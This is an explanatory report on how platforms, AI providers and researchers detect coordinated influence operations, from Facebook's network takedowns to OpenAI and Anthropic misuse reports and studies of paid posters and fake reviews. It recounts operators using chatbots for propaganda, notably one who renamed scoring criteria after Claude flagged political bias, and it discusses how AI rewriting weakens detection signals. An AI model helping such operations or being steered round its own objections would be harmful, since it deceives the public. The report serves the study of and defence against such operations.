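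In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher (2021), Facebook's head of security policy, set out the company's new policy on "coordinated social harm", meaning networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break the platform's rules systematically and cause harm on or off it. He argued for treating them as a network because the whole group can do far more harm than any single post, so deleting posts one at a time doesn't stop it. Under the policy, Facebook could reduce the reach of the core accounts, Pages and Groups, or disable them.

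The company first used it against people associated with Querdenken ("lateral thinking"), a German movement against coronavirus restrictions. They had used "authentic and duplicate accounts" to spread the claim that the restrictions were part of a plan to strip Germans of their freedoms, and typically portrayed violence as the way to stop it. Facebook had repeatedly removed individual posts for health misinformation, hate speech and incitement. This time it removed the network and blocked its web domains, but did not ban all Querdenken content. The network had fewer than 150 accounts, Pages and Groups, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

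Under Facebook's 2021 policy, using authentic accounts no longer protected a group from removal (The Nation Thailand, *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm*, 2021), but the policy still applied only to groups that repeatedly broke content rules. Querdenken's network had done that for months. Most of the InfoLeaders' posts, such as complaints about corruption or praise for a party, would not break those rules. The policy would therefore apply more easily to a violent movement of volunteers than to a quiet network of paid posters, although only the paid network hides who is behind it.

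Meta kept the idea for a while under other names. In December 2021, Meta (2021) added rules against mass reporting and against brigading, in which people work together to harass or silence others through mass comments or posts. The first brigading case was a network in Italy and France that targeted medical professionals. Meta's report for the second quarter of 2022 listed "coordinated violating networks" in Greece, India and South Africa, according to ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook*. Neither of Meta's main security reports from 2026 has a chapter on brigading, mass reporting or coordinated violating networks, though the rules may still be in force.

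Meta still removes whole networks of real people when the networks belong to terrorist groups or drug cartels. It calls these removals "Strategic Network Disruptions", and the 2026 reports describe many of them. Meta does this only when it has classified the organisation as dangerous, and it is unlikely to classify a political party or a public relations firm that way.

### Payment that nobody declares

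A rule against undeclared payment fits recruits much better, because they can break it while using their real names and expressing permitted opinions. TikTok bans paid political advertising. Before the 2025 election, Moldova's state news agency reported that TikTok also has extra transparency and verification requirements for accounts belonging to parties and politicians (Moldpres, 2025). Since October 2025, a European Union regulation has required paid political messages to carry a label naming the sponsor, but Moldova is not an EU member.

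Breaches of such a rule are hard to prove because a platform has an invoice when a party buys an advertisement from it, but no record when a curator sends a recruit cryptocurrency. The extra checks on politicians' accounts do not help, since recruits present themselves as ordinary citizens. TikTok or Meta could act after a newspaper published the payments, but neither could find the breach with its own records.

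Operators also know what advertising rules don't cover. The French and Spanish network paid for patriotic advertisements with no political content, which built a real audience, and then posted political material to that audience for free.

### The objection from lawful organising

Any rule against coordination by real people can also catch a trade union, a protest movement or a party's volunteers. When Facebook announced its policy, The New Daily (2021) warned that it could greatly affect how the site treats organised political and social movements. AFP quoted David Agranovich, Facebook's director of threat disruption, as promising to be "careful and deliberate" in distinguishing people who come together organically to seek social change from "adversarial networks" that cause harm.

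That is reasonable as a statement of intent, but the actual safeguard in the 2021 policy was the requirement of repeated rule-breaking. It protects lawful protesters because they don't habitually incite violence, and it protects recruits for the same reason. If Meta dropped the requirement so that it could act against recruits, it would have to distinguish them from volunteers by who pays or directs them, which it can't see. A platform that banned both Moldova's InfoLeaders and Romania's Georgescu supporters for coordinating would have punished several thousand apparent volunteers to stop a few hundred paid participants.

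Even an accurate report of foreign activity can harm lawful campaigners by association. On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm, some of whose accounts were posting against AI data centres. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported this alongside a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that he was worried by the talk of a "Chinese psyop" and pointed out that politicians as far apart as Greg Abbott and Kathy Hochul shared some of the concerns about data centres. X described the debate as legitimate.

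### X's bot farm and the data that went missing

The farm had about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 posted about AI and energy. Those accounts posted cartoons, probably made with ChatGPT, of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X gave no details of the operators, their ties to China, their reach or what the other accounts were doing. It is also unclear whether X removed the farm. X wrote that it suspends accounts that violate its authenticity policy, which TechRadar took to mean that it had suspended these, while Axios thought it unclear what X would do.

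In October, before the US midterm elections, X announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). Two weeks later, Graphika was still finding accounts linked to the Chinese campaign on X.

Twitter used to let outsiders check such claims. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it gave researchers six sets of posts from networks that had discussed that year's US midterms, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had no likes. The tweet with the most engagements had 31,303. A tweet can influence people who don't click like, but these networks mostly had no visible audience.

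The total includes one exception, a network of only 16 accounts that produced 24,579 of the tweets and collected about 1.36 million likes, an average of 55 per tweet. Its most prominent account, in the name of Alicia Smith, had 24,319 followers and several dozen tweets with more than 5,000 engagements each. The network used the hashtags of left-leaning activists who promise to follow one another back, so it could reach real people who already shared the opinions it posted. Real people recruited into an operation may start with an advantage here, because they already have friends and followers.

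The same data include an example of what fake accounts can't do. An account from a China-linked network, posing as a Floridian, asked organisers in Tallahassee how to join a rally for abortion rights. When they replied, it apologised that a business trip would keep it away and asked for something to do online. Its English was a little off, as was that of other accounts in the network. AI can now correct the English, and a local recruit could attend the rally.

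Researchers have also used such data to test coordination detectors. DiResta counts more than 70 analyses by the Stanford Internet Observatory between 2019 and 2024, and calls X's August announcement the platform's first public takedown in years. The supply of data has shrunk in other ways too. Only vetted researchers can use Meta's archive of posts from removed networks, although Meta publishes some technical indicators openly. Meta's list of threat reports (2026) shows that it moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports during 2025.

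Other disclosures have too little detail to check. TechNave's *X suspended 800 million accounts in a year* repeats a total that X gave British lawmakers and that combines spam with manipulation. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) is more regular, but each entry gives little beyond the number of YouTube channels, the language, usually a country, and whom the channels supported or criticised. In April 2026, for example, Google closed 992 channels linked to India that supported an Indian political party in Hindi and Marathi. Readers can't tell from the bulletin whether a small office ran hundreds of fake channels or hundreds of party workers ran one each, which is the essential fact for anyone interested in recruits.

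### What the platforms never catch

None of these reports identifies an account whose holder had proved they were a unique human. Operators may rarely use such people, or platforms may rarely catch them. It could also be that few users have had to verify themselves, or that the rules give platforms no reason to look.

If 100 networks of fake accounts and 100 networks of recruits were active, and a platform caught half of the fake-account networks but only 2% of the recruit networks, its reports would describe 50 of the former and two of the latter. Recruit networks would make up about 4% of the published cases but half of the active networks. These numbers are invented, but the bias is hard to avoid because platforms report only the networks they catch.

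This also weakens Meta's argument that behavioural detection holds up against AI, because a network that its signals miss, and that nobody else reports, never appears in the evidence. The evidence about reach has a similar problem. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes removing a Romanian network before it could build an audience. If platforms tend to catch clumsy operations early, the published cases will make influence operations look less effective than they are.

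The number of removals also depends on how much effort platforms put into finding networks. In 2025, TikTok removed three networks with just over 400 accounts before its August statement on Moldova, and five more with at least 7,593 accounts by the end of September. The approaching election probably brought more activity, but TikTok was also investigating more than 90 leads in the three months before the vote, so the totals alone can't show how much of the increase came from each.

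Researchers can estimate how much manipulation a platform misses by buying some, because they know what the platform should have caught. The NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, did this with fake engagement. On Instagram, comments on advertisements reached 340% of the expected number after 72 hours. X and YouTube let through about 25% and 21%, and TikTok none. This is a poor result for Instagram, given Meta's confidence in its detection. However, bought engagement is much easier to detect than real people posting opinions to meet a monthly quota. To produce a similar figure for these recruits, researchers would have to hire real people to post and count how many the platform stopped.

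## What AI companies see when their models write the posts

The Moldovan curators told their recruits to reword posts with ChatGPT. TikTok and Facebook received only the reworded versions, but the requests went to OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT. When people use a chatbot on a company's servers, the company has the prompt (the instruction they typed) and the model's answer. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, search this material for influence operations and publish reports on the ones they ban.

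These reports contain strong evidence of AI-written text and often of covert direction. They describe hardly any people posting from their own accounts, although real people appear in other roles, such as hired researchers and radio staff. No case below involved a personhood check.

### What operators type into a chatbot

AI companies can see the prompt behind a post, which often shows a purpose that the post itself doesn't. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments about data centres raising household electricity bills, in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. An American who simply dislikes data centres would have no reason to ask for that. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers users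 who prompted in Russian and told the model to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian, which is very clear written evidence that they intended to deceive.

Prompts also show which posts belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan operator who asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise, and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comment. Anthropic could see all 50 in one reply, while an outside investigator would have to infer their common author after several accounts had posted them. In Bangladesh, one person ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts in every batch.

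AI companies can also see internal paperwork, because people who run influence operations use chatbots to write reports for their bosses. The Chinese users asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed keeping backup accounts and separating the work on each account so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. In an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, which Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator reused one instruction file across hundreds of sessions, and the file named the senior officials who were to receive the work. Reporters in Moldova needed months undercover to collect this kind of evidence.

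AI companies can also see the translations that operators request when they work across languages. One of the Russian users repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of Telegram channels aimed at Germany, France, the United States and other countries, including one that posed as an American news outlet. A romance scam ring in Cambodia, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), used ChatGPT to translate between its Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. Anyone directing recruits in a foreign language has the same need.

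### From one generated post to a network

A provider doesn't need a watermark (a hidden pattern in generated text) to match a published post to its model's output, because it has the original to compare. In the Russian case, OpenAI started with AI-generated promotional posts and found them on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The posts advertised the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel.

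Investigators then sampled 36 articles on the institute's website that were linked to named experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited a paper on migration to an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another article called Germany's governing parties the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call them the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so the text was probably machine-translated. Investigators could not have found these articles in their own records, because OpenAI's models had written none of them, but a few AI-written advertisements led them to this much larger body of material.

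A match between a post and a model's output is weaker evidence the more the wording has changed. Anthropic found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that was identical to text Claude had produced. Headlines on a related story at RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, differed slightly from Claude's version. An identical paragraph is close to conclusive, but a similar headline is much weaker evidence because two people summarising the same news may choose nearly the same words. A recruit who follows instructions to reword everything can weaken the evidence in a minute.

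For accounts it has not matched, a provider is in much the same position as any outside researcher. OpenAI banned a Chinese network it named "Tech and Tariffs" and suspected it was connected to a set of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. None of those X accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly reposted the accounts that had, and once both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours.

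Because two strangers can easily quote the same post, OpenAI checked every account that had quoted it. All of them looked inauthentic, with creation dates in late 2025 and few or no followers. This is convincing, but it depends on the accounts being new and having so few followers. The same check would have missed recruits who had used their accounts for ten years.

### Staff who did not know whom they served

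The best case involving real people comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. OpenAI named one of the two operations in the report "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented manager. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that operators in Russia used Clark's name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers' employer was the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for studying relations between India and Latin America. It published more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

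Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". The case therefore involves real people and covert direction, but little AI text. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with its models. They did use it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

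An AI-text detector would have been little use against the researchers, who wrote much of their own work, and they would have passed any personhood check. A journalist who joined them would not have learned much either. Moldova's recruits knew they were part of a political project, and their curators talked freely, but the center's staff could have revealed only that they had a boss called Mia Clark. OpenAI found the operation because the people above the staff used a chatbot for their office work.

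The same operators claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Peru in the name of Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. They said some schools complied and returned photographs. Operators have reason to exaggerate to their superiors, and these ones also took credit for things they had not done, but OpenAI confirmed that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

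The International Burke Institute is a less clear case. OpenAI found online traces suggesting that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They might have been knowing partners or as unaware as Mia Clark's researchers, and the operators' prompts aren't enough to tell which. The institute also claimed on its website that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that it used real researchers' names. Using names this way is easier to expose, because the researchers can deny any involvement.

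An operator can also try to influence what a real person says without employing them. The Chinese users who wrote about electricity bills posed as students, mothers, clerks and other Chinese immigrants in the United States. They had ChatGPT write messages from these personas encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the United States, to talk about failures of American policy. OpenAI thought the tactic was new. If it had worked, the video would have been a real person's opinion in that person's own words. Calling the speaker a recruit would be unfair, and only the messages from invented admirers, not the video, would reveal the operation.

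### Activists, editors and a radio station

Anthropic's cases involved more people who knew what they were doing. One of three Iranian operations it disrupted ran from a seminary in Mashhad and included a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or Catapult. Dozens of activists there repackaged public reports by Iran's security services under personas with no visible link to those services, and paid campaigns spread the results through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. As in the Moldovan network, many people worked from centrally supplied material, but these activists used personas. Anthropic banned three Claude accounts across the three operations. It had the planners' doctrine manuals and persona systems, but not a record of what each activist posted.

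The Russian cases involved professional media workers. Four Claude users edited or produced material for Russian state outlets. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Moldovan news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles and amplified false claims about President Sandu before the 2025 election, which the InfoLeaders were also trying to influence. The deception came later, when the same story appeared in several outlets and seemed independently confirmed. Writing for Sputnik is hardly covert, since its ownership is well known. In Latin America, a contractor's articles also went to a supposedly independent Telegram channel.

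An operator can supervise local staff closely, as one did at a radio station in the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker in Bangui used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, along with contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also scored employees' articles and asked Claude which employees to keep. When Claude flagged that the scoring was politically weighted, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. Staff with such contracts almost certainly noticed the Russian connection, but to listeners the station sounded like an ordinary local one.

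Of these operations, the one in Kenya comes closest to combining AI text, covert direction and real people's accounts. The operator had Claude format each batch of 50 tweets so that somebody could copy them all at once. Anthropic mentions local influencers as well as fake accounts in the network, and notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay influencers for such work. However, it did not identify the influencers or establish that anyone had paid them.

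### Seventy newsrooms and seven reporters

Anthropic traced an operation without recruits, a network of about 70 invented news sites, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, supporting different political sides in different countries. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, with the tone adjusted for each region.

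Anyone watching the sites could have noticed that timing, which was strong evidence of coordination. Other evidence linked the sites to a single operator. They all used the same hosting setup, LKM had registered their domains within ten weeks, and Anthropic had the Claude account that wrote or rewrote the stories. About 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts promoted the stories, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

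In "Bogus Bylines", the second operation in OpenAI's October report, Iranian operators instead invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and had it draft pitches to editors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that almost 100 articles appeared on roughly a dozen small or medium-sized outlets. One had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

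LKM published about 90 times as many articles but, as far as anyone can tell, reached far fewer people. The Iranian pieces reached more because real editors accepted them and showed them to their existing readers. Bot Mutiny cites a similar pattern across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, in which content placed in real media tended to spread further than content from fake accounts.

The invented reporters were not especially well hidden. One, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelancer, but X showed that his account connected through a West Asian version of its app, and Instagram placed his account in Iran. An editor who checked might have caught this before publishing. These location labels would not have raised doubts about a real freelancer in Ohio working secretly for the same operator.

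### Measuring how far the posts went

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. It describes how far content spreads beyond the accounts that the operator controls. In the companies' usage:

- Category One is activity on one platform with no sign of spreading.
- Category Two covers several platforms, still with no breakout.
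- Category Three adds some signs that real audiences have picked the content up.
- Category Four has gone to operations whose material established outlets published or broadcast.
- Ratings above that depend on broad public attention or an effect on policy.

The ratings for the cases above are as follows.

| Operation | Real people involved | What the model mainly produced | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
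| Dark Clark | Hired researchers, apparently unaware | Internal reports | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Editors who accepted them | Edited articles and pitches | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | None known | Social media comments | 2 |
| Central African radio | Station staff | Scripts, posts and contracts | 4 |
| Iranian institutions | Dozens of activists | Plans, personas and translated content | 3 |
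| International Burke Institute | Perhaps a handful in Israel | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| LKM's news sites | None known | News articles | 2 |
| Kenyan tweets | Possibly local influencers | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| Tech and Tariffs | None known | Comments and cartoons | 1 |

These numbers are not fully comparable. OpenAI's definition of Category Three requires some breakout to authentic audiences. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it reported no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried them. The operation seems to fit Category Two under OpenAI's definition.

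A rating can also rest on an operator's own claims. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that it had placed an earlier operation in Category Three largely because the operation appeared to have partnerships with British websites. Later research by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and others showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. Dark Clark's Category Five rating has a firmer basis, since newspapers printed the stories, a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them, and some of the fakes prompted fact-checks and official denials. This evidence doesn't show whether the stories changed anyone's mind.

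An operation can get a low rating because it was banned early, as with the platforms' takedowns, and the rating also depends on who posts the text. OpenAI found that some posts from a single AI-generated batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and thought the popularity of the accounts was probably a main reason. So a poor result for a batch posted through empty accounts is weak evidence of how the same batch would do if 200 people with friends posted it.

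### Work that never reaches the provider

Operators can divide the work among several companies' models, which leaves each company with only some of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other firms' video generators. Lautman reports that researchers found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude at Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group's operations and may be connected to Dark Clark. Companies can combine their evidence by sharing tips. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI passed on information about activity on OpenAI's service.

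Sharing doesn't help when no company receives the prompts. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an operator can run it on their own computers. The developer gets no record of the requests and can't ban the user.

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Weeks later, according to CyberScoop, the user returned with prompts indicating that the operation had gone ahead. The user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI had evidence of one account, and would probably have had no evidence if the user had also used a local model for editing.

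A refusal therefore at most delays a capable operator, and rewording a short political comment doesn't require a powerful model. OpenAI could not explain why its June operators had used an American chatbot to criticise American AI, though convenience seems likely. The published cases probably overrepresent operators who were careless or felt safe enough to describe their employer to a chatbot, as the Iranian users did while hiding behind VPNs.

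When an operation uses recruits, what the AI provider can see depends on who does the writing. If a central office generates 200 versions of a post and hands them out, the provider can see the whole batch, and the recruits don't need to use a chatbot at all. If 200 recruits each reword the post themselves, the provider sees 200 separate requests to make a paragraph sound friendlier. If 20,000 other people in the same country asked for similar help with a post that day, the recruits would account for about 1% of the requests, and nothing in any single request would distinguish it from the rest.

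A provider could look for many users pasting in the same paragraph on the same day. This might have worked on Moldova's network in January 2025, but not by June, when recruits no longer received a shared paragraph. This search would also catch students given the same homework and volunteers openly sharing a party's text, so somebody would still have to find out who was directing the users.

### The price of looking

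AI companies argue that reading prompts lets them stop an operation before it finds an audience and provide evidence that nobody else has. Anthropic argues that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services, and that its reports help other developers, governments and civil society recognise similar patterns. The Dark Clark researchers, for instance, might otherwise never have learned whom they worked for. This is a real benefit, and banning an account that orders fake news in batches of 15 harms very few legitimate interests.

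People tell chatbots things they would never post. Investigators looking for covert influence operations have to read political requests, and some of the signs they rely on, such as VPN use, are also common among people with good reason to hide. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks Iran, so a dissident in Tehran who wants Claude's help with a Persian essay against the government has to use a VPN, as a propagandist there would. Investigators can tell the two apart only by reading more of their conversations.

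Mistakes and disclosures could harm the people accused. Both companies share some findings with authorities, and Anthropic's public report gives the home district of the lone Bangladeshi operator, who supported a party that had lost power in an uprising. The operator was inventing news and may deserve little sympathy, but the same process could endanger someone wrongly suspected. Outsiders can check the published posts, domains and account names, but not the prompts behind the accusations. OpenAI also had a stake in its June cases, since one campaign attacked the data centres that AI companies want and accounts connected to the other attacked OpenAI directly. Its evidence may be sound, but readers have to trust an interested party's account of the prompts.

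How intrusive the search is depends on where it starts. Anthropic began its Central African investigation with a tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, which gave it a specific operation to look for. An automated search for fixed batches or a known instruction file also requires much less reading of private conversations than a search for political opinions. Finding recruits one by one would require the most reading and produce the weakest evidence, because their prompts look like everyone else's, so providers have a much better case for looking for the person who writes the instructions.

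## Studies of real people paid or recruited to post

OpenAI can't easily pick one recruit's request out of thousands like it, and platforms have much the same trouble with recruits' posts. Some researchers have avoided the problem by finding a job site, Telegram group or Facebook group that organises posters and following the people there to their accounts. They knew who the recruits were before they tested any signal, so they could measure how many recruits a method catches and how many innocent people it flags. Their samples also include recruits whom no platform had caught, who never appear in takedown reports.

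All the posters in these studies are real people, though some used invented identities. They range from people directed by a national intelligence agency to people acting without direction. Almost none of the text is AI-written, because nearly all the data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. We therefore have to judge whether a signal would survive AI rewriting by looking at what produces it.

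### Posting jobs on Weibo

In the early 2010s, anyone in China could order retweets on ZhuBaJie or SanDaHa, two websites where customers posted small jobs for workers to take. Many of the jobs were on Weibo, the Chinese counterpart of Twitter. To attract new workers, both sites made their records public, including which Weibo account had done which job. In *Man vs. Machine*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2014) collected records of 20,416 campaigns with about a million tasks and identified 34,505 accounts. Weibo had already blocked 5,558 of these accounts, or 16%, which is a rare estimate of how many hired posters a platform catches.

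The remaining 28,947 accounts did not look suspicious at first. More than three quarters had been active for at least a year, and most had more followers than accounts they followed. Customers often insisted on established accounts, since a retweet from an empty one is worth little. Wang and colleagues describe the accounts as fake, and many workers probably kept one just for jobs. So real people were posting under covert direction, but not always from genuine accounts.

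The workers differed from ordinary users in how they behaved. Two thirds of them had exchanged comments with at most one other person. They posted in bursts less than a minute apart and at unusually regular intervals. They used phones for only about 10% of their posts, compared with 36 to 46% for ordinary users, because they needed a web browser to collect and submit jobs. Low phone use is now a poor clue, since recruits can do everything on a phone, as Moldova's did through Telegram.

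Wang and colleagues gave 35 measures of this kind to a random forest, a program that classifies each account by combining the results of many decision trees. It missed 3.4% of the workers and wrongly flagged 6.2% of ordinary active users. Both error rates fell to about 1% for "professionals", those who had completed more than 100 tasks. Professionals made up 8.9% of the workers and did 90% of the work. With a stricter setting, the program wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary users and still caught 92% of the professionals.

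None of the 35 measures depends on how a post is worded, so rewriting posts with AI would leave them mostly unaffected. It might indirectly weaken one based on comments. Workers' posts drew few comments, probably because they were dull, and a chatbot can write posts that people want to answer.

The study has a serious weakness in how it treats verified accounts. One of its two comparison groups consisted of 71,890 users who had verified themselves with a phone number or a national ID. Wang and colleagues counted these users as innocent, reasoning that people who could be held legally liable were highly unlikely to sell their posts. An operator with verified recruits would benefit from that assumption. The study provides no test of this assumption because it doesn't report how many of the paid workers had verified themselves.

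### Comments traded in Instagram pods

A pod is a group whose members like and comment on one another's posts so that the platform's ranking system will show those posts to more people. Most Instagram pods meet on Telegram. Before submitting a link, a member must like or comment on other members' posts, as the pod's rules require. Bots often check that members have done this and can remove those who haven't. Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) gathered 1.8 million Instagram posts that members had submitted to more than 400 of these groups for *The Pod People*. Half the users submitted a post within a minute of publishing it.

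Pods are evidence about real people who help one another by arrangement, not about covert direction, because no operator chooses what pod members say. The arrangement is still useful to an operator because a like from a recruit can carry a post to the recruit's real friends, which a like from an account with no real friends can't do. A screenshot in *Influencer Cartels* (2024) shows Instagram suggesting a post to someone who did not follow its author, and naming a person they did follow who had liked it.

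Weerasinghe and colleagues trained a detector to tell pod posts from posts by randomly chosen users with similar levels of engagement. Its AUC was 0.94 for pods that required both comments and likes, and 0.91 for pods that required only likes. For the pods that required comments, it caught 87% of pod posts and wrongly flagged 14% of the other users' posts.

The strongest clue in the comment pods was vague praise. Strangers who owe someone a comment tend to write something like "great shot," while friends hold conversations. AI would remove this clue more easily than any other in these studies, because a chatbot can read the caption and write a specific remark in a second. More detailed comments may already have caused some of the study's errors. In a sample of 20 misclassified posts, some of the pods involved required comments that addressed the caption or reached a minimum length. Meeting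 those requirements took members effort in 2020, but it takes almost none with a chatbot.

Counts and timing would remain as signals, such as unusually many comments for the number of likes. The detector did well on pods that only traded likes, where wording mattered less, so it would probably get worse but not fail completely. Surprisingly, it used no information about who commented on whose posts. If forty strangers comment on one another's posts every day and on hardly anybody else's, that pattern stays the same however well they write. Friends also comment on one another's posts, but a group of friends seldom has hundreds of members, and the average pod had 918.

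The researchers also tried to measure whether pods work. After users joined one, comments on their other posts at least doubled in 70% of cases. But the researchers relied on the detector to separate these posts from pod posts. If it missed posts from the pods with stricter rules, some of the apparent gain in ordinary interest came from pod members.

### Amazon reviewers who really bought the product

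The trade in fake Amazon reviews is the closest commercial parallel to a recruit with a verified account, because it involves real customers, real purchases and a hidden sponsor. A seller advertises a product in a private Facebook group. A member buys it on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) followed about 23 such groups, which averaged 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day. Research assistants sampled roughly 1,500 advertised products, which the team compared with 2,714 competing products from the same search results.

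Hollenbeck and his colleagues tried to identify products whose sellers buy reviews, rather than individual fake reviews. He told Nautilus that reviewers earn money only if their reviews get past Amazon's filter, so they write what seems authentic. The products, however, cannot avoid sharing reviewers.

Suppose four sellers offer a garlic press, a dog lead, a night light and a phone stand. Ana, Ben and Carla have never met, but they are in the same Facebook group.

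- Ana buys and reviews the garlic press, the dog lead and the night light.
- Ben buys and reviews the garlic press, the night light and the phone stand.
- Carla buys and reviews the garlic press, the dog lead and the phone stand.

Each of the nine reviews comes from a customer who has the product at home, and nothing in any of them need look odd. Now draw a link between every two products that have a reviewer in common. Four products make six pairs, and all six are linked. He and colleagues measure this with the clustering coefficient, which is the share of a product's pairs of neighbours that are also linked to each other:

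C = (linked pairs of neighbours) / (all pairs of neighbours)

The garlic press has three neighbours, which make three pairs. All three pairs are linked, so C = 3/3 = 1. A toaster with honest reviews might also have three neighbours, because one customer also reviewed a kettle, another a novel and a third a bicycle pump. But nobody reviewed more than one of those three products, so none of the pairs are linked and C = 0/3 = 0.

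One enthusiastic, honest customer can also create such a cluster, as Ana does by linking three products on her own. A cluster becomes suspicious when several people produce the same links. Here, the garlic press shares two different reviewers with each of the other products.

Two products rarely share reviewers by chance. In Amazon's Home and Kitchen category, which He and colleagues also analysed, 6.1 million people had written 11 million reviews of about 65,000 products, or roughly 170 per product. If reviewers picked products at random, two products would share an average of 170 × 170 / 6,100,000 reviewers, or about 0.005, which is one shared reviewer for every 210 pairs. If two sellers each get 50 reviews from the same group of 16,000 members, the average is 50 × 50 / 16,000, or about 0.16, which is one for every six pairs. If only 1,000 of the members write most of the reviews, it rises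 to about 2.5 per pair. Real customers don't buy at random, since people who need a kettle may also need a toaster, so the true average for ordinary products is higher than 0.005, but it is still far below the averages for the group.

A seller can close this gap only by finding new reviewers for each product, which is slow and expensive, so AI rewriting would barely affect the signal. On the test products, the network measures alone reached an AUC of 0.890, caught 79.7% of the review buyers and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the competitors. The review text alone reached an AUC of 0.857 and caught only 55.9% of the buyers, though with fewer false alarms. All the measures together reached an AUC of 0.932.

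He and colleagues also tried to find review buyers without knowing any in advance. They sorted the Home and Kitchen products into 20 groups, and two groups with only 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. This result is weaker than it sounds, because their own detector identified the suspected buyers using the same network measures that helped to form the groups.

A more recent study, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026), has a better check on its results. The team used only public data for detection, then compared the results with what they had seen separately in Facebook broker groups. They recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products that brokers had advertised. Some of the other 13 may also have been bought in groups that the team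 wasn't watching.

### What "Verified Purchase" verifies

Amazon puts a "Verified Purchase" tag on a review if the reviewer bought the item there. All nine reviews in the example would have the tag, and it would be accurate. The PayPal refunds, which make the reviews dishonest, happened where Amazon couldn't see them.

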